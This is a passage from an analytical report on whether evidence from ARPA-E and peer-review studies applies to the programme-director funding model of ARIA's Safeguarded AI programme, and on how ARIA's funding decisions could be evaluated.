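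Both analyses cover only funded proposals, so they cannot show how well reviewers screen out bad ideas. Citations are also an imperfect measure, particularly of unusual work that takes years to be appreciated.

These findings matter more as UKRI's award rate falls, because its panels increasingly have to turn down good proposals, and their scores are least informative when comparing good proposals with each other. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best fifth of applications and that the funder then choose among them by lottery or by its own priorities. Choosing by priorities would resemble ARIA's approach, except that ARIA's programme directors can also fund proposals that reviewers placed outside the top group.

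### How far the results apply to AI safety

ARPA-E's programmes usually had measurable engineering targets. One programme for electric car batteries specified how much energy they should store and at what cost. ARIA's cybersecurity projects can also be tested, by having a red team attack the software. There is no equivalent test for a TA1.1 mathematician's work, so a director has less evidence of whether it is on track.

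Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research with a clear mission on young technologies, in fields where the existing innovation system works badly. Safeguarded AI mostly fits, since it had a definite aim and few companies had a commercial reason to pay for a common mathematical language. The model would suit a researcher less well if they wanted to find out whether quantitative guarantees are the right aim.

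ARPA-E's projects were also larger and longer than those in TA1.4. They averaged $2.4 million and 2.7 years, which allowed nearly 11 quarterly reviews. The six TA1.4 teams had an average budget of about £567,000 and at most 18 months, or six reviews. A director who spots a problem at the third review of a TA1.4 project has at most nine months left to fix it.

The applicants differed too. ARPA-E encouraged only some applicants to write full proposals after seeing their concept papers, so its reviewers had fewer very weak ideas to score. The TA1.2 and TA1.3 call had no concept papers, so its full proposals probably varied more in quality. That would make reviewers' scores more informative and make it riskier for a director to overrule them.

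Companies led many of ARPA-E's projects, and some measures of success suit companies better than universities. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that a study of its start-ups had left out those that came from university research. Patents would be an even worse measure for TA1, where teams had to give away their results.

The American studies also offer little evidence on how to fund a field that changes during the grant. When ARIA cancelled TA2, it moved the money within months. A research council panel that had already ranked its proposals would have had no routine way to do this. This speed could be the strongest argument for using programme directors in AI research, but it helps only if the director judges the field correctly, and the ARPA-E data do not test whether directors do.

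### What can be measured at ARIA

The National Academies had data on ARPA-E's first six years and still thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the agency's long-term effects. ARIA is less than six years old, so it is too soon to judge whether its programme directors pick better research than a research council would.

The small number of projects is a problem as well as time. If the director had promoted half of the 22 TA1.1 projects against the reviewers' scores, the success rates of the two groups of 11 would have to differ by roughly 40 percentage points before an evaluator could rule out chance with much confidence. The evaluator would need to combine results from many ARIA programmes, even though their subjects have little in common.

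ARIA could already report how often its directors depart from reviewers' scores, since reviewers score each proposal that reaches full review. It could also publish how long it takes to sign agreements, how many milestones it changes and how many projects it stops at go/no-go points. For the theory teams, ARIA's planned surveys on whether other teams use their results would be more informative than citations.

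Outside researchers would need ARIA's help to study its funding decisions, because the agency is exempt from freedom of information requests. Goldstein and Kearney visited ARPA-E and removed all identifying details from its data before taking the data away. ARIA could allow the same, and could also ask rejected applicants what happened next. Some of them will have taken their ideas to EPSRC or another funder. If high-scoring proposals that ARIA turned down later did well elsewhere, that would be evidence against its directors' judgement. The ARPA-E study could not collect such evidence.
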